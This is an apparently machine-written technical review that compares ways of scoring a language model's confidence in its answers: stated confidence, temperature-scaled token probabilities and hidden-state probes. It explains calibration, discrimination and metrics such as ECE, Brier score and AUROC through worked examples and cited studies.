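# Comparing confidence scores for language models: internal-state methods against temperature scaling and stated confidence on question answering

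## What is compared, and why

A language model will answer almost any question, rightly or wrongly, so anyone who acts on an answer needs some idea of how far to trust it. A confidence score is an estimate, from 0 to 1, of the probability that the answer is correct. A user can use the score to set a rule, such as publishing answers that score above 0.9 and sending the rest to a human. Whether the rule works depends on two separate properties of the score.

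Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the usual illustration: of 100 predictions that each carry a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. Discrimination is how well a score ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, whatever its scale. A score can have either without the other. Take ten answers, of which seven are correct:

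| | The seven correct answers get | The three incorrect answers get | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score A | 0.70 | 0.70 | perfect | none |
| Score B | 0.99 | 0.95 | poor | perfect |

Score A matches the accuracy exactly, but it is the same for every answer, so a user cannot use it to find the three errors. Score B is 0.95 for every error and 0.99 for every correct answer, but a user who takes 0.95 at face value will accept all ten. Mapping 0.95 to 0 and 0.99 to 1 makes score B perfect. No mapping can help score A, because it would still give every answer the same score. Recalibration means fitting such a mapping on labelled answers, which are answers already marked correct or incorrect.

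The base rate, the share of a dataset's questions that the model answers correctly, also matters because it varies so much between datasets. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-14B, an open-weight reasoning model with 14 billion parameters, on short factual questions. It answered correctly in 72.9% of attempts on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 6.6% on SimpleQA-Verified, a much harder set. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.73 would be almost perfectly calibrated on TriviaQA but would overstate accuracy by 66 percentage points on SimpleQA-Verified.

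### Where a confidence score can come from

One question in that experiment was which UK city was first to be a European City of Culture, in 1990. The correct answer is Glasgow. Qwen3-14B wrote "But I'm not 100% sure" in its reasoning, then answered York with a confidence of 85 out of 100.

The 85 is a stated confidence, a number that the model writes when prompted for one. Collecting it requires only sending a prompt and reading the reply, so it works with any commercial model behind a text-only interface. A user with text-only access can also ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree, though Xi and colleagues estimate that this takes roughly ten times the computation or more.

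A different score comes from token probabilities. A model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Before each token, it computes an unnormalised score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, multiply the probabilities of an answer's tokens to get the probability of the whole answer. For the question above, this would be the probability of the tokens that spell "York", given the question and all the reasoning before them. A user needs an interface that returns log-probabilities, or a copy of the model, to get this score.

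The probability a language model assigns to an answer measures how likely that string of words is, not how likely the answer is to be true. Jiang and colleagues give a reading-comprehension example in which the correct answer "devoted" gets a probability of 0.04 and its paraphrase "dedicated" gets 0.94. Reasoning models probably add a further distortion, because once a model has written several paragraphs concluding that the answer is York, the word "York" is almost certain to come next, whether or not the reasoning is sound.

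A model's hidden states are the vectors of activations it computes at every layer and token position. It computes the logits from the last layer's vector. Qwen3-14B has 40 layers, and each vector has 5,120 numbers. A probe is a small classifier that takes one of these vectors and predicts whether the answer is correct. Using a probe doesn't change the model. Xi and colleagues read the vector at the last token before the answer begins, and their probe gives the York answer a score of 0.665. This method requires the model's weights or a host that provides activations.

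Hidden states could in principle give better confidence scores than next-token probabilities. The model computes those probabilities from its last hidden state, so that state contains all the information in them and may contain more. Whether a probe can find the extra information with a limited number of labelled examples is an empirical question. In their survey *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models*, Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues (2025) observe that open-box methods, which use the model's internals, can be more informative than methods that use only its last layers, but they leave open which performs better. They also note that many companies now offer their models only through interfaces that rule out open-box methods.

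This comparison would show teams that use a closed model how much they lose by not having access to its hidden states. Teams that run an open-weight model compute the hidden states anyway, and would learn whether using them is worth the work of labelling thousands of answers as correct or incorrect.

### What one answer can show

The wrong answer "York" does not show that the probe is the better method, even though the probe's score of 0.665 is nearer to zero than 0.85 is. Calibration is a property of groups of answers. If scores are calibrated, 15 of every hundred answers scored 0.85 are wrong, as are 33 or 34 of every hundred scored 0.665, and York could be one of the wrong answers in either group. York alone cannot show discrimination either, because measuring that requires ranking at least one correct answer against one incorrect answer.

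How this example came into print is another reason for caution. Xi and colleagues were checking a procedure that overwrites stated scores with probe scores, in order to fine-tune a model on the result. From a pool of 14,951 training answers they picked out 493 where the two scores differed by 18 to 22 points, and they list five of these. York is the only wrong answer among the five:

| Model's answer | Correct? | Stated confidence | Probe |
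|---|---|---|---|
| Times Square | yes | 0.95 | 0.727 |
| United States of America | yes | 0.95 | 0.742 |
| Elizabeth | yes | 0.99 | 0.806 |
| Chris Huhne | yes | 0.95 | 0.749 |
| York | no | 0.85 | 0.665 |

Stated confidence is closer to the truth on the four correct answers. Over all five answers, the mean squared error is 0.146 for stated confidence and 0.137 for the probe. This puts the probe slightly ahead, but without the York row stated confidence would lead. The questions also come from TriviaQA's training split, which supplied the probe's training examples, so the probe may have been trained on some of them, with answers marked right or wrong. A sound comparison needs many answers, an unselected sample, and questions that were not used to fit either score.

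### Labels are a second difference

These scores differ in how much labelled data they need, as well as in the access they require. Raw stated confidence and raw token probability need no labels. Temperature scaling divides the logits by one fitted number, which *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) fits on 1,000 labelled questions. Xi and colleagues use about 10,000 labelled answers to fit the 5,121 numbers in their probe (one weight per entry of the vector, plus an offset), and further labelled questions to choose among 1,760 combinations of layer, type of activation and training setting.

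If a study compares such a probe with raw stated confidence, the probe's lead may come from its access to the model's internal states, its training on labelled answers, or both. The results of Xi and colleagues partly separate these effects. On TriviaQA, the expected calibration error (ECE), an average gap between confidence and accuracy, is 0.178 for raw stated confidence and 0.014 for the probe. Recalibrating the stated scores by isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing step function to labelled TriviaQA answers, lowers their ECE to 0.013, so the probe has no calibration advantage on this dataset when both methods use labels.

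The gap in discrimination remains after recalibration. AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores above a randomly chosen incorrect one, is 0.948 for the probe and 0.825 for the stated scores, both before and after. Recalibration applies a non-decreasing mapping, which cannot move a lower-scored answer above a higher-scored one.

The remaining gap may not come from hidden states alone. Isotonic regression uses the labels only to adjust a single number, while the probe uses them to weight 5,120, so the two methods can differ widely in what they learn from the same number of labels. A stricter control would use the same labels to train a classifier on the features available from the model's outputs. Xi and colleagues include such a control, a logistic regression on the stated score, the length of the reasoning, the number of hesitations in it and the token probability.

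| Score | Least access needed | Typical use of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Raw stated confidence | text | none |
| Recalibrated stated confidence | text | fits a mapping of one number |
| Raw token probability | log-probabilities | none |
| Temperature-scaled token probability | log-probabilities | fits one number, often on about a thousand answers |
| Classifier on output features | text, or log-probabilities if it uses them | fits a few weights |
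| Probe | model weights | fits thousands of weights, often on thousands of answers |

### History

Temperature scaling was used in image and document classification before it was applied to question answering. In 2017 Guo and colleagues found that neural networks had become more accurate but less well calibrated than those of a decade before, and that adjusting their confidence with one fitted number, the temperature, corrected most of the miscalibration. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, ECE fell from 16.5% to 1.3%. They assumed that the fitting data and the test data came from the same distribution. Jiang and colleagues applied the technique to question-answering models such as T5 without that assumption, fitting on some datasets and testing on others. Scaling still helped, but the fitted temperature was 1.35, while the best temperature for the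 test datasets was 1.13.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that Anthropic's larger models gave well-calibrated probabilities over lettered multiple-choice options. They then fine-tuned models with an added output that predicts, from the question alone, the probability that the model will answer correctly. After training on trivia, this output still tended to be higher for mathematics, code and story-completion questions that the model could answer than for those it could not, but its probabilities on these questions were poorly calibrated.

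In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network to judge whether a statement is true from a language model's hidden states. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), by Servedio and colleagues, the network reads the activations of OPT-6.7b or Llama 2-7b, both 32-layer models, as the model processes the statement. They trained it on five topics and tested it on a sixth. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) reports that it reached 71% accuracy, against 53% for asking the model directly with five worked examples in the prompt. Here too, the method with access to hidden states had far more labeled examples. *Truth is Universal* (2024) adds that the classifier was trained only on affirmative statements and that Levinstein and Herrmann showed it failed on negated ones.

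In the same year, Tian and colleagues studied stated confidence in models fine-tuned with human feedback in *Just Ask for Calibration*. Xi and colleagues cite this paper for the finding that stated confidence scores outperform token-level probabilities. They also cite later studies that found the stated scores systematically overconfident.

### The two questions

A comparison of confidence scores has to establish first whether access to hidden states adds anything to recalibrated outputs. The TriviaQA figures above suggest that it improves discrimination but not calibration. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports a similar split with different scores. Before recalibration, one of its two probes had the best ECE and the other had the best Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome. Platt scaling, which fits a slope and an offset, then lowered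 the ECEs of four scores computed from the model's outputs to between 0.016 and 0.037, generally below those of the probes. The linear probe still had the best Brier score by a small margin, so the best method depended on the metric.

The remaining question is whether any gain holds on a different dataset, since the questions people ask in use seldom resemble the labelled ones. Averaged over three datasets not used for fitting, the recalibrated stated scores of Xi and colleagues have an ECE of 0.274, up from 0.013 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.062 for their probe. That favours the probe by a wide margin, but all three datasets consist of short factual questions much like TriviaQA's. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the probe still ranked answers usefully, but its probabilities were no longer calibrated.

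## Choosing the metrics

Xi and colleagues compared a probe with recalibrated stated confidence scores on TriviaQA. The two methods had nearly the same ECE, but the probe had a much higher AUROC. Because the choice of metrics can determine which method looks better, researchers should make it before they see any results.

### Five metrics on one example

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 60 of them correctly. Score A gives every answer 0.60. Score B gives 0.95 to 60 of the answers, 54 of which are correct, and 0.50 to the other 40, 6 of which are correct. Score B is overconfident in both groups, whose accuracies are 0.90 and 0.15. But the lower group contains 34 of the model's 40 errors, so a user can find most of the errors by checking the answers scored 0.50.

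To compute ECE, one sorts the answers into bins by confidence, usually ten or fifteen bins of equal width. The gap in each bin is the difference between its accuracy and its mean confidence, and ECE is the average gap, weighted by bin size:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/n) × |aₖ − cₖ|

Here n is the number of answers, nₖ the number in bin k, aₖ the accuracy in that bin and cₖ its mean confidence. Score A puts every answer in one bin, where accuracy and mean confidence are both 0.60, so its ECE is 0. Score B's ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.17. A reliability diagram plots aₖ against cₖ and shows whether a score is too high or too low, which ECE doesn't show because it uses absolute differences.

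AUROC compares every correct answer with every incorrect one:

AUROC = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher + half the tied pairs) / all pairs

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. There are 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs here. Under score B, the correct answer scores higher in 54 × 34 = 1,836 of them, and 54 × 6 + 6 × 34 = 528 are ties. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of (1,836 + 264) / 2,400 = 0.875. Under score A, every pair is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as random guessing.

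For the Brier score, let pᵢ be the score of answer i and yᵢ its outcome, 1 if correct and 0 if not:

Brier = (1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower Brier scores are better. Score A gets 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, and score B gets 0.1555. If an answer's true chance of being correct is q and its confidence score is p, the expected squared error is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². This is smallest when p equals q, so a method gets its best expected Brier score by reporting the true probability. Statisticians call a metric with this property a proper scoring rule. ECE isn't one, because a score that always equals the base rate gets a perfect ECE of 0, just as the true probabilities do.

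Log loss is also proper:

Log loss = −(1/n) Σᵢ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

Log loss differs from the Brier score mainly in how heavily it penalizes a confident error. A wrong answer has a log loss of 3.0 at a score of 0.95 and 6.9 at 0.999, while its squared error never exceeds 1. At a score of exactly 1 the log loss is infinite, so a model that states 100% confidence in one wrong answer has an infinite log loss over the whole dataset. Researchers can cap the scores, at 0.99 for example, but then the result depends on the cap. Log loss therefore suits token probabilities and probes better than stated confidence.

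| | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.673 |
| Score B | 0.17 | 0.875 | 0.1555 | 0.485 |
| Score B, remapped to 0.90 and 0.15 | 0 | 0.875 | 0.105 | 0.364 |

Score B does better than score A on every metric except ECE. Score A has the lower ECE even though it doesn't help a user find the errors. The last row shows score B after recalibration, which removes all of its calibration error.

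### Splitting the Brier score

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score is a sum of three terms:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is Σₖ (nₖ/n)(cₖ − aₖ)², the squared counterpart of ECE, and lower is better. Resolution is Σₖ (nₖ/n)(aₖ − b)², where b is the base rate, or overall accuracy. It measures how far each group's accuracy is from b, and higher is better. Uncertainty is b(1 − b). It depends only on the questions and the model's answers, so it is the same for every confidence score computed for those answers.

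In the example, the uncertainty term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Score A's reliability and resolution terms are both zero, so its Brier score is 0.24. Score B has a reliability term of 0.6 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.35² = 0.0505 and a resolution term of 0.6 × 0.30² + 0.4 × 0.45² = 0.135, so its Brier score is 0.0505 − 0.135 + 0.24 = 0.1555.

Recalibration can reduce reliability to zero, but it cannot raise resolution, because it never splits a group of answers that share a score. The best Brier score recalibration can reach is therefore uncertainty minus resolution, which is 0.105 for score B. If a method has high resolution, some labelled answers are enough to correct its poor reliability, but raising low resolution requires new information about the answers.

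Resolution and AUROC both measure how well a score separates correct answers from incorrect ones, but only AUROC depends on whether the correct answers get the higher scores. If score B gave 0.95 to the group that is 15% correct and 0.50 to the group that is 90% correct, its resolution would still be 0.135, but its AUROC would fall to 0.125.

The decomposition is exact only when all answers in a bin have the same score. Continuous scores vary within a bin, which leaves a small remainder.

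### What a user loses at a given threshold

The Brier score is also twice the average loss of a user who publishes answers scoring above a threshold t and withholds the rest, if all thresholds from 0 to 1 are equally likely. Here t is the accuracy at which publishing and withholding are equally good for the user, so publishing a wrong answer has a loss of t and withholding a correct one has a loss of 1 − t. The user publishes a wrong answer with score p at every threshold below p, so its average loss over all thresholds is p²/2. The user withholds a correct answer at every threshold from p upwards, so its average loss is (1 − p)²/2. Both are half the squared error, and the Brier score is the mean squared error.

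Most users have one threshold in mind and can compute the loss there directly. Miscalibration increases that loss only when it puts answers on the wrong side of the threshold. At t = 0.8, a user with score A withholds all 100 answers, for a loss of 60 × 0.2 = 12. With score B, the user publishes the upper group, for a loss of 6 × 0.8 + 6 × 0.2 = 6, and remapping doesn't change this. At t = 0.3, the lower group's inflated score of 0.50 under score B is still above the threshold, so the user publishes everything and the loss is 40 × 0.3 = 12, as with score A. Remapping lowers that group's score to 0.15, so the user withholds it and the loss falls to 6.

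Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, build a metric on this idea. Their EURO (expected utility renormalised by the oracle) divides what the user gains at a given threshold by what a perfect score would gain, and the area under the curve over all thresholds summarises it in one number. They test it on a task with 50% accuracy and four artificial scores:

| Score | Values | ECE |
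|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 1 if correct, 0 if not | 0 |
| Probabilistic oracle | 0.75 if correct, 0.25 if not | 0.25 |
| Base rate | always 0.5 | 0 |
| Noisy base rate | random between 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.125 |

The probabilistic oracle separates every correct answer from every incorrect one, but it has the worst ECE of the four. The area under the EURO curve is 1 for the oracle and 0.75 for the base-rate score, with the probabilistic oracle in between. At 50% accuracy, this area equals one minus the Brier score, so the older metric would have ranked the four scores in the same order. EURO is more useful to someone who knows roughly how harmful errors are, because Subramani and colleagues also report it separately for low, medium and high thresholds.

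### How bins hide errors

ECE depends on where the bins begin and end, which has nothing to do with the model. Suppose a bin from 0.9 to 1.0 holds 50 answers with a score of 0.92, all correct, and 50 with a score of 0.98, of which 45 are correct. Mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.95, so the bin adds nothing to ECE, even though confidence and accuracy differ by 0.08 in each group of 50.

In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove that, given unlimited data, binning never overstates the true calibration error and may understate it badly. For any set of bins, there is a case with a binned error of 0 and a true error of at least 0.49. In practice the effect is smaller but still matters. They recalibrated an ImageNet classifier by Platt scaling and measured its error (the square root of reliability) with different numbers of bins. The error was about 0.02 with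 15 bins, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice as large.

Unless its bins are narrow, expected calibration error (ECE) may make a probe look better calibrated than it is, which would skew a comparison with stated confidence. A probe gives almost every answer a different score, so each bin mixes scores, and overconfidence at some can cancel underconfidence at others. A model that states its confidence tends to use a few round numbers, so researchers can prevent this cancellation by giving each number its own bin.

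### Why small samples raise ECE

Narrow bins hold fewer answers each, so chance deviations between confidence and accuracy tend to be larger. ECE takes the absolute value of the gap in every bin, so these deviations add up instead of cancelling.

The size of this effect is easy to work out for a perfectly calibrated score that spreads n answers evenly over ten bins of equal width. Each bin holds m = n/10 answers. In a bin with mean confidence p, the accuracy differs from p only by chance, and the difference is approximately normal with mean 0 and standard deviation √(p(1 − p)/m). The mean absolute value of such a variable is √(2/π), or 0.798, times its standard deviation. Over the bin centres 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, √(p(1 − p)) averages 0.396. The expected ECE is therefore

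0.798 × 0.396 / √m = 0.316 / √m

With ten bins and a true calibration error of zero, the expected ECE is 0.045 for 500 answers (m = 50) and 0.014 for 5,000 answers (m = 500). With fifteen bins, the expected ECE for 500 answers rises to about 0.055.

In a small sample, the bias in ECE is also smaller for a method with only a few distinct scores, which gives that method an unfair advantage. After remapping, score B occupies only two bins. Its expected ECE on 500 answers would be 0.016, about a third of the figure for the evenly spread score, although both are perfectly calibrated.

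Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) studied the bias by simulation in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*. They fitted curves to the confidence scores and accuracies of ten image classifiers, generated artificial data with a known calibration error, and compared the estimates with the true value. The upward bias was largest for perfectly calibrated models, which is a problem when comparing methods after recalibration. They also measured how much data a test needs to detect miscalibration with a 5% false alarm rate. Detecting an error of 0.02 took more than 10,000 answers, and with fewer than 500 answers the test reliably detected only errors above 0.10. Their measure is again the square root of reliability, so the thresholds for ordinary ECE may differ somewhat. Even so, a difference of 0.001, like the one between the probe and the recalibrated stated scores on TriviaQA, is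 far too small to interpret.

The bias can also lead researchers to choose the wrong method. For each of the ten classifiers, Roelofs and colleagues chose among three recalibration methods: temperature scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning, which replaces each score with the accuracy of its bin. Choosing by standard ECE gave the same method as choosing by their best estimate of the true error for three of the ten classifiers.

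### Equal-count bins, debiasing and smoothing

Equal-count bins each hold the same number of answers instead of covering the same range of scores. They help when scores bunch together, as they did for most of these image classifiers, because equal-width bins then put nearly all the answers in the top bin and leave too few in the others to give a reliable accuracy. In the simulations, equal-count bins consistently had the smaller bias, but they do not remove it. When scores are already evenly spread, the two kinds of bin coincide, and the expected ECE on 500 answers stays at 0.045. With stated confidence, half the answers may share the value 0.95, and no bin boundary can divide them. The simplest solution is to use one bin per distinct value.

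Roelofs and colleagues add a rule for choosing the number of bins. They start with two equal-count bins and increase the number, stopping just before accuracy would fall from one bin to the next. ECE computed this way identified the right recalibration method for seven of the ten classifiers. The rule assumes that accuracy rises with confidence, which may not hold for a probe on an unfamiliar dataset.

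Debiasing subtracts an estimate of what chance contributes. For squared error, Kumar and colleagues use a correction from meteorology:

debiased reliability = Σₖ (nₖ/n) × [(cₖ − aₖ)² − aₖ(1 − aₖ)/(nₖ − 1)]

The second term estimates the variance of the bin's accuracy, which is the squared gap expected from chance alone. They prove that the number of answers needed for a given precision then grows with the square root of the number of bins, whereas without the correction it grows in proportion to the number of bins. For a perfectly calibrated score, the corrected estimate averages about zero, so it must sometimes be negative, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out. A small negative value means only that the test found no miscalibration.

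Ordinary ECE has no such exact correction because it uses absolute values. Kumar and colleagues propose an approximate correction, which simulates new accuracies around the observed ones, measures how much the added noise raises ECE, and subtracts that amount. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) replaces the simulation with a faster integral. In Kumar and colleagues' image experiments, the corrected estimate came much closer to the truth, but the correction is only partial for a perfectly calibrated score. The observed gap already includes noise and the simulation adds noise a second time, so under the normal approximation above, the corrected ECE averages 2 − √2, or 59%, of the uncorrected one. On 500 evenly spread answers, it falls from 0.045 to about 0.026.

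A more transparent option is to report the unmodified ECE alongside the range of values that chance would produce. To find this range, the evaluator simulates an outcome for each answer, with the probability of being correct equal to the answer's score, then computes ECE on these outcomes and repeats the process a thousand times. The results show the range of ECEs for a perfectly calibrated method with the same scores. An observed ECE inside this range is no evidence of miscalibration.

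Smooth ECE addresses the problem of bin edges, which can make ECE change sharply when scores barely move. If 50 of 100 answers are correct and all 100 have a score of 0.50, ECE is 0. If the scores of the correct answers then rise to 0.501 and those of the incorrect answers fall to 0.499, ECE with ten equal-width bins jumps to 0.499, because the edge at 0.5 puts the correct and incorrect answers in separate bins. Fifteen bins have no edge there, so ECE stays at 0. ECE computed separately for each distinct score, without bins, would also go from 0 to 0.499. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram, Lee and colleagues, 2024) analyses these jumps in general.

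Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, replace the bins with a weighted average that slides along the scale:

smooth ECE = ∫₀¹ |(1/n) Σᵢ K(t, pᵢ)(yᵢ − pᵢ)| dt

At each point t, the formula averages the errors yᵢ − pᵢ of all answers, giving the most weight to those with scores close to t. The weights K follow a bell curve, reflected at 0 and 1 so that no weight falls outside the scale. In the example with 0.501 and 0.499, the positive and negative errors lie so close together that they cancel, and smooth ECE barely changes. The result depends on the width of the bell curve, which Błasiok and Nakkiran derive from the data and make proportional to the calibration error. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), a study of language models, fixes the width at 0.05 to make its values easier to compare with ordinary binned ECE, although this slightly weakens the mathematical guarantees.

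Smoothing doesn't solve the sampling problem. According to *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* (2022), any method based on bins or kernels must trade statistical confidence against detail along the scale. Smooth ECE also doesn't measure discrimination, because a constant score at the base rate has a smooth ECE of 0 too. In the tool-calling test of Subramani and colleagues, two baselines that did not use hidden states had a smooth ECE of 0.02, averaged over six models, against 0.07 for a classifier on late-layer activations. But the classifier's area under the EURO curve was 0.87 against 0.78, so its scores were better for deciding which outputs to trust. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) recommends plotting calibration together with sharpness, a measure of how informative the scores are, because smooth ECE plots alone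 made it hard to choose between two recalibration methods.

### A study in which the metrics disagree

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, ran a comparison whose outcome depends on the metric. They tested five Qwen2.5 models, four of them instruction-tuned (0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters) and one a base model (7 billion), on six tiers of questions. Three tiers test factual recall (the most popular fifth of PopQA, the least popular fifth, and SimpleQA), and three test reasoning (GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and the easier and harder levels of MATH). For each of the 30 combinations of model and tier, they used 300 questions for training, 100 for calibration and 100 for testing. They fixed their hypotheses and pass rules in a version-controlled protocol before running the study.

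The comparison covers three confidence scores. For stated confidence, the model picks one of five labels, from certain to no idea, and a fixed table converts the label into a probability. For sampling agreement, the model answers ten times at a sampling temperature of 0.8, and the score reflects how much the answers agree. The probe reads the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. Its training labels record whether the ten sampled answers differed in meaning more than they did for the median question, not whether the answer was correct.

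In the protocol, sampling agreement was expected to have the lowest ECE, followed by the probe and then stated confidence. On the full test data, the ECE was 0.043 for sampling agreement, 0.037 for the probe and 0.036 for stated confidence. The gap between the highest and lowest was 0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.016 to 0.027, so the prediction failed under the criterion set for it.

Those three figures come from different sets of questions because each score was missing for some combinations of model and tier. The base model, for example, used essentially two of the five labels, and the protocol excluded its stated confidence in every tier. In a later run that repeated the probe stage at more layers, stated confidence covered 1,166 test questions, the probe 2,400 and sampling agreement 2,451. Ghosh and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on the 842 questions, from ten combinations,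 that had all three scores. Of the answers to these questions, 28.15% were correct.

| | ECE, 15 bins | ECE, 10 bins | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.033 | 0.0017 | 0.0316 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.034 | 0.0022 | 0.0515 | 0.152 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.070 | 0.068 | 0.0081 | 0.0637 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence has the best ECE and the worst Brier score, and sampling agreement has the reverse. Sampling agreement has the better Brier score because its resolution is twice that of stated confidence, which outweighs its poorer calibration. After recalibration, the stated scores stay close to the base rate, as score A does, though less extremely. In nine of the ten combinations, they never exceed 0.50.

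The lead of stated confidence over the probe in ECE also depends heavily on the number of bins, falling from 0.013 with fifteen bins to 0.001 with ten. Chance alone adds about p(1 − p)/n to reliability for each occupied bin, or about 0.002 in total for 842 answers spread over ten bins. It adds less for the stated scores, which occupy fewer bins, but a reliability of 0.0017 or 0.0022 is still close to what a perfectly calibrated score might show. The table therefore gives little reason to think that either method is better calibrated than the other. Chance would give a useless score a resolution of only about 0.002, well below the differences in the resolution column.

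Part of the resolution probably comes from differences between the ten combinations. Ghosh and colleagues recalibrated each score separately within each combination, so the score incorporates that combination's accuracy. Across the test data, this raised the correlation between stated confidence and the probe from 0.086 to 0.83, which they attribute mostly to differences in difficulty. If the same holds for the 842 questions, some of the resolution of all three scores reflects which model and tier produced the answer. Removing that shared part would increase the relative advantage of the probe and of sampling agreement.

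The study supports weaker conclusions about probes in general than the table suggests. A probe trained on disagreement among samples uses one pass over the prompt to estimate what sampling measures with ten answers, so it is unsurprising that it comes second to sampling. A probe trained on correctness might do better or worse. The models are small and come from one family, and the matched questions cover a third of the planned combinations, with fewer than 100 questions each. The 500 questions per combination are also well short of the protocol's target of 2,000. Automated grading matched human grading on 195 of 200 outputs. All five errors marked correct mathematics answers as wrong, so accuracy on the reasoning tiers is slightly understated. The stated scores also depend on the wording of the request, since scores from the three formats that Ghosh and colleagues tried had rank correlations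 of 0.25 or less with one another.

Other papers also report that these metrics can disagree. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) found across 80 models that good calibration did not guarantee good ranking of errors. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) warns that ECE can stay low when scores cluster around the average accuracy.

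### Comparing across datasets

A Brier score means little without the base rate. At Qwen3-14B's accuracies on TriviaQA (72.9%) and SimpleQA-Verified (6.6%), a constant score equal to the base rate would have Brier scores of 0.198 and 0.062, so a probe with 0.10 on each would be useful on TriviaQA and worse than a constant on SimpleQA-Verified. The Brier skill score corrects for this:

Brier skill = 1 − Brier / (b(1 − b))

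The Brier skill score is 1 for perfect confidence scores, 0 for a constant confidence equal to the base rate, and negative for anything worse than that constant. In the study by Ghosh and colleagues, it is 0.15 for stated confidence, 0.25 for the probe and 0.28 for sampling agreement. It can fall sharply on a new dataset. For example, a constant confidence of 0.73 is close to the base rate on TriviaQA, but on SimpleQA-Verified it would have a Brier score of 0.50 and a skill score of about −7.

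Researchers should compute AUROC within each dataset and then average the results, unless telling easy datasets from hard ones is part of the task. Suppose a score gives every TriviaQA answer 0.73 and every SimpleQA-Verified answer 0.07. Its AUROC is 0.5 within each dataset but 0.85 when 1,000 answers from each are pooled, because most correct answers come from TriviaQA and most incorrect ones from SimpleQA-Verified.

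The precision of AUROC estimates also varies between datasets. AUROC compares correct answers with incorrect ones, so the estimate is noisier when either group is small, and only 66 of 1,000 SimpleQA-Verified answers are correct. For a true AUROC of 0.75, the standard Hanley–McNeil approximation gives a standard error of 0.035 on those answers and 0.016 on 1,000 TriviaQA answers.

Coverage is the share of answers for which a method returns a usable score. A model asked to state its confidence may not give a number, or may give one that a program cannot read. If the answers without a score are mostly wrong, leaving them out changes the base rate and every metric with it. Researchers should compare methods on the answers that all of them cover, as in the matched comparison, and report each method's coverage on the full set.

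### A minimum set

| Report for each dataset | Reason |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and number of answers | The base rate fixes what a constant score would achieve, and the number of answers limits how small a difference is meaningful |
| Brier score and Brier skill | The Brier score is proper and reflects both calibration and discrimination; skill makes it comparable across datasets |
| AUROC | It shows the ranking of answers, which a strictly increasing recalibration cannot change |
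| ECE with equal-count bins, the number of bins, and the ECE expected from chance | It shows how far the scores are from usable probabilities, and the chance value guards against reading noise as miscalibration |
| Reliability diagram | It shows the direction of the error and whether the scores have collapsed into a narrow range |
| Coverage | Without it a method can look better by leaving out hard answers |

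If a report can headline only one metric, the Brier score is the safest choice, because a method can't do well on it by giving every answer the same score or by ranking answers well with badly scaled scores. A user with a known threshold should add the expected loss from decisions made at that threshold. Log loss is also useful where very confident errors are especially harmful, as long as the report states how it caps scores of 0 and 1.

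Researchers should recalibrate every method on the same labelled answers and compute the Brier score and ECE before and after, to separate the effect of the labels from that of the confidence score itself. They should also resample the questions to get a confidence interval for each difference between methods.

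## Choosing datasets, splits and correctness labels

The value of any metric for a confidence score depends on the questions and the rule used to grade the answers. A probe that beats stated confidence on trivia may do worse than it on mathematics, and a different grader can change which answers count as errors.

### What makes a set of datasets diverse

The datasets should differ in answer format, in how much they test knowledge or reasoning, and above all in base rate.

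Multiple-choice questions are easy to grade, but a model can get them right by chance. If it can answer a share k of the questions without guessing and picks at random among m options on the rest, its expected accuracy is k + (1 − k)/m. With four options, an accuracy of 84% would mean that it answers about 79% of the questions without guessing and gets another 5% right by luck. The best confidence score for a random pick among four options is 0.25. Option order can also matter, so Xi and colleagues asked each of their 1,502 MMLU test questions in four orders, with the correct option once in each position.

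Short written answers are much harder to guess correctly, but they need a grader that recognises different wordings of the same answer. A long-form answer, such as a biography, is usually only partly right, so there is no clear right-or-wrong label to compare with a single confidence score. Researchers must either grade each claim separately or set a rule for when the whole answer passes. The nine datasets below avoid this problem because each question has one answer that a grader can mark right or wrong.

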